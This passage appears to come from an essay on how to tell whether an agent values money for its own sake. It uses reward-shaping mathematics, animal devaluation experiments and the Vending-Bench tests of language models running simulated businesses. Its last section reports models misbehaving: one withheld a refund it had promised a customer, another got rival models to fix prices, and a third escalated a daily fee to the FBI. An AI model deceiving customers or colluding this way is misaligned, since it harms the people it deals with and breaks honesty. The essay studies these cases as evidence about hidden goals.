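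We could do the same for the trader by assigning a utility of 1 to every history in which she makes exactly the trades she actually makes. She would then be a perfect maximiser even if she traded at random and lost everything. This description would fit whatever she did, so we can't use it to predict what she would do if something changed.

We can rule out the trick by assigning numbers only to certain outcomes, such as her balance at the end of the year. Random trading then no longer fits, and the claim that she is maximising her balance could now be false. But, as Sen would have expected, we had to decide that the balance was what mattered before we could check her choices against it.

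The inference from being hard to exploit to having a utility function is also doubtful. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid being exploited. The trader has such a gap if she wants purchasing power but has no purchases in mind. She can't rank 100 loaves or ten weeks' rent against 150 loaves or seven and a half weeks' rent. So she might swap the first for the second, and then the second for 99 loaves or 9.9 weeks' rent, which is worse than what she started with. But she can prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, and her preferences remain as incomplete as before.

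### A reward for being rich

Even if we know that an agent is maximising some total reward, it can be hard to find out whether money is part of that reward, as research on reinforcement learning shows. In reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

Designers often add small rewards to help a program learn, and these can go wrong. In one well-known case they rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this:

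new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before an action, s′ is the situation after it, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that gives each situation a number. They proved that this addition doesn't change which policies (rules for choosing actions) are best.

Suppose a woman has $100 and γ is 0.9. She can buy a dinghy today, which is worth 10 to her. Or she can work today, have $200 tomorrow and buy a boat worth 15. The boat's discounted value is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, which is more than 10, so she works.

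Now let Φ be her wealth, with each $10 counting as 1. If she buys the dinghy today, she gets

10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0

If she works, she gets 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 today. When she buys the boat tomorrow, she gets 15 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −5. Her total is

8 + 0.9 × (−5) = 3.5

The boat is still better by 3.5. Both totals have gone down by 10, which is the value of the $100 she started with, and she can't do anything about that now. In general, each situation's Φ goes into the sum at the end of one step and comes out again at the start of the next. After T steps, the total is

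old total − Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T)

where s₀ is the first situation and s_T is the last. If the last term shrinks to zero, only the starting value remains.

Suppose one woman wants money only to buy a boat, while another wants the boat too but also gets a reward of 8 for growing richer and a penalty for spending. They make the same choices, so nobody can tell them apart by watching. Even closing the boatyard wouldn't reveal the difference if both plan perfectly and have an endless future in which the second woman's extra rewards and penalties can cancel out. The theorem holds however actions lead to outcomes, because later penalties cancel all the reward she gets for growing richer, little by little if she never spends the money.

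A deadline can distinguish the two women, because the second doesn't have to give back the last reward. If today is the last day and there is nothing to buy, the first woman has no reason to work, but the second gets 8 for working and −1 for resting. The last term also doesn't shrink if wealth grows as fast as discounting reduces its value, as it did in the party fund at a 5% discount rate.

Changing the circumstances can also expose a reward that has become attached to the wrong thing. Suppose a learner gets the extra reward for going to work rather than for being richer, because work used to make her richer. While work pays, she behaves like the other two women. If it stops paying, she will keep going to work.

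A simple love of money is easier to detect, but it can still stay hidden for a long time. Suppose the woman with $200 gets a reward of 1 for every day she keeps it. Keeping it forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, which is less than the boat's 15, so she buys the boat. An observer who saw only this purchase couldn't tell that she liked having money. But if the boat were worth only 5, she would keep her money, while a woman who didn't care about having it would still buy the boat. If the reward were 2 a day, keeping the money would be worth 20, and she wouldn't buy even the boat worth 15.

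### Spoiling the food

Psychologists tested this kind of change on animals long before anyone tried it on a machine. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had earned, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced no food, so they couldn't learn anything new from the results. The rats that had developed an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. They had been pressing to get that food, and could connect the lever with the food they no longer wanted.

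Adams reported a complication the following year. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses cut back when he spoiled it for them, but rats with 500 presses behind them kept pressing much as before. Psychologists call this a habit. (It is harder to produce in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.)

The worthless-currency test is an outcome devaluation test for the trader. If she keeps trading after the currency becomes worthless, she may value money for its own sake, or she may be acting out of a habit formed over thirty years. It also helps to ask whether she would stop trading if her balance grew just as fast without her.

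| Agent | Works when money can buy nothing? | Works when the balance grows anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Saver, with a purpose or with purposes to come | No | No |
| Lover of money | Yes | No |
| Someone who loves trading | Yes | Yes |
| Someone with a habit of trading | Yes, at least for a while | Yes, at least for a while |
| Pure accumulator | Unclear | No |

A person who loves money only while it can buy things would give the same answers as the savers. To tell them apart, we could let the money keep its buying power and offer each of them something she wants at a fair price. The saver with a purpose will buy her boat. The saver whose purposes will come later will buy when something suits her, though we may have to wait years to find out. The person who loves money only while it can buy things will be reluctant to spend it, and as far as anyone can tell, the pure accumulator will be too.

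The last row is difficult because the pure accumulator would look like someone who loves either spending power or money, whether she stopped or carried on. So no result would be evidence for a pure accumulator in particular.

### Running a vending machine

Language models that run businesses are one place to look for an agent with only instrumental goals. Vending-Bench, a test made by Andon Labs, gives a model a simulated vending machine and $500. The model has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. In the first version, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried it. Some runs went badly wrong. In one, the model treated the business as closed and, when the fee was still taken from its account, tried to report this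 to the FBI as a crime.

The second version of Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and counts only the money in the bank at the end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 in February 2026. Andon Labs had told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. When it competed with vending machines run by other models, it got those models to agree on prices.

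The model was instructed to finish with as much money as possible, and it can give that instruction as its reason for collecting money. Its simulated dollars can't buy anything once the year is over, so without the instruction, its behaviour could look like love of money. Omitting the instruction is like leaving the saver's boat out of Kenton and colleagues' model.

How the models spend money also suggests that they are responding to the end they were given. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.6, competing against other models, spent far more than its rivals on capacity for the first ten months and then switched sharply to making a profit. An agent that cares about its balance on the last day should do roughly this, whereas one that enjoyed having money every day would have found those ten months hard. An agent that cares about the final balance should also stop ordering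 stock that it won't have time to sell.

None of this shows whether the model follows the instruction for its own sake, is pursuing a high score, or has acquired a liking for money that happens to agree with the instruction. A devaluation test would be simple to run. Halfway through the year, Andon Labs could tell the model that its balance no longer counts and that it will be scored on how many customers get the snack they wanted. A model that had only been carrying out its assignment should start spending its savings on stock and cutting its prices. If it kept its prices up and its money in the bank, Andon Labs would next need to check whether it had understood the message.
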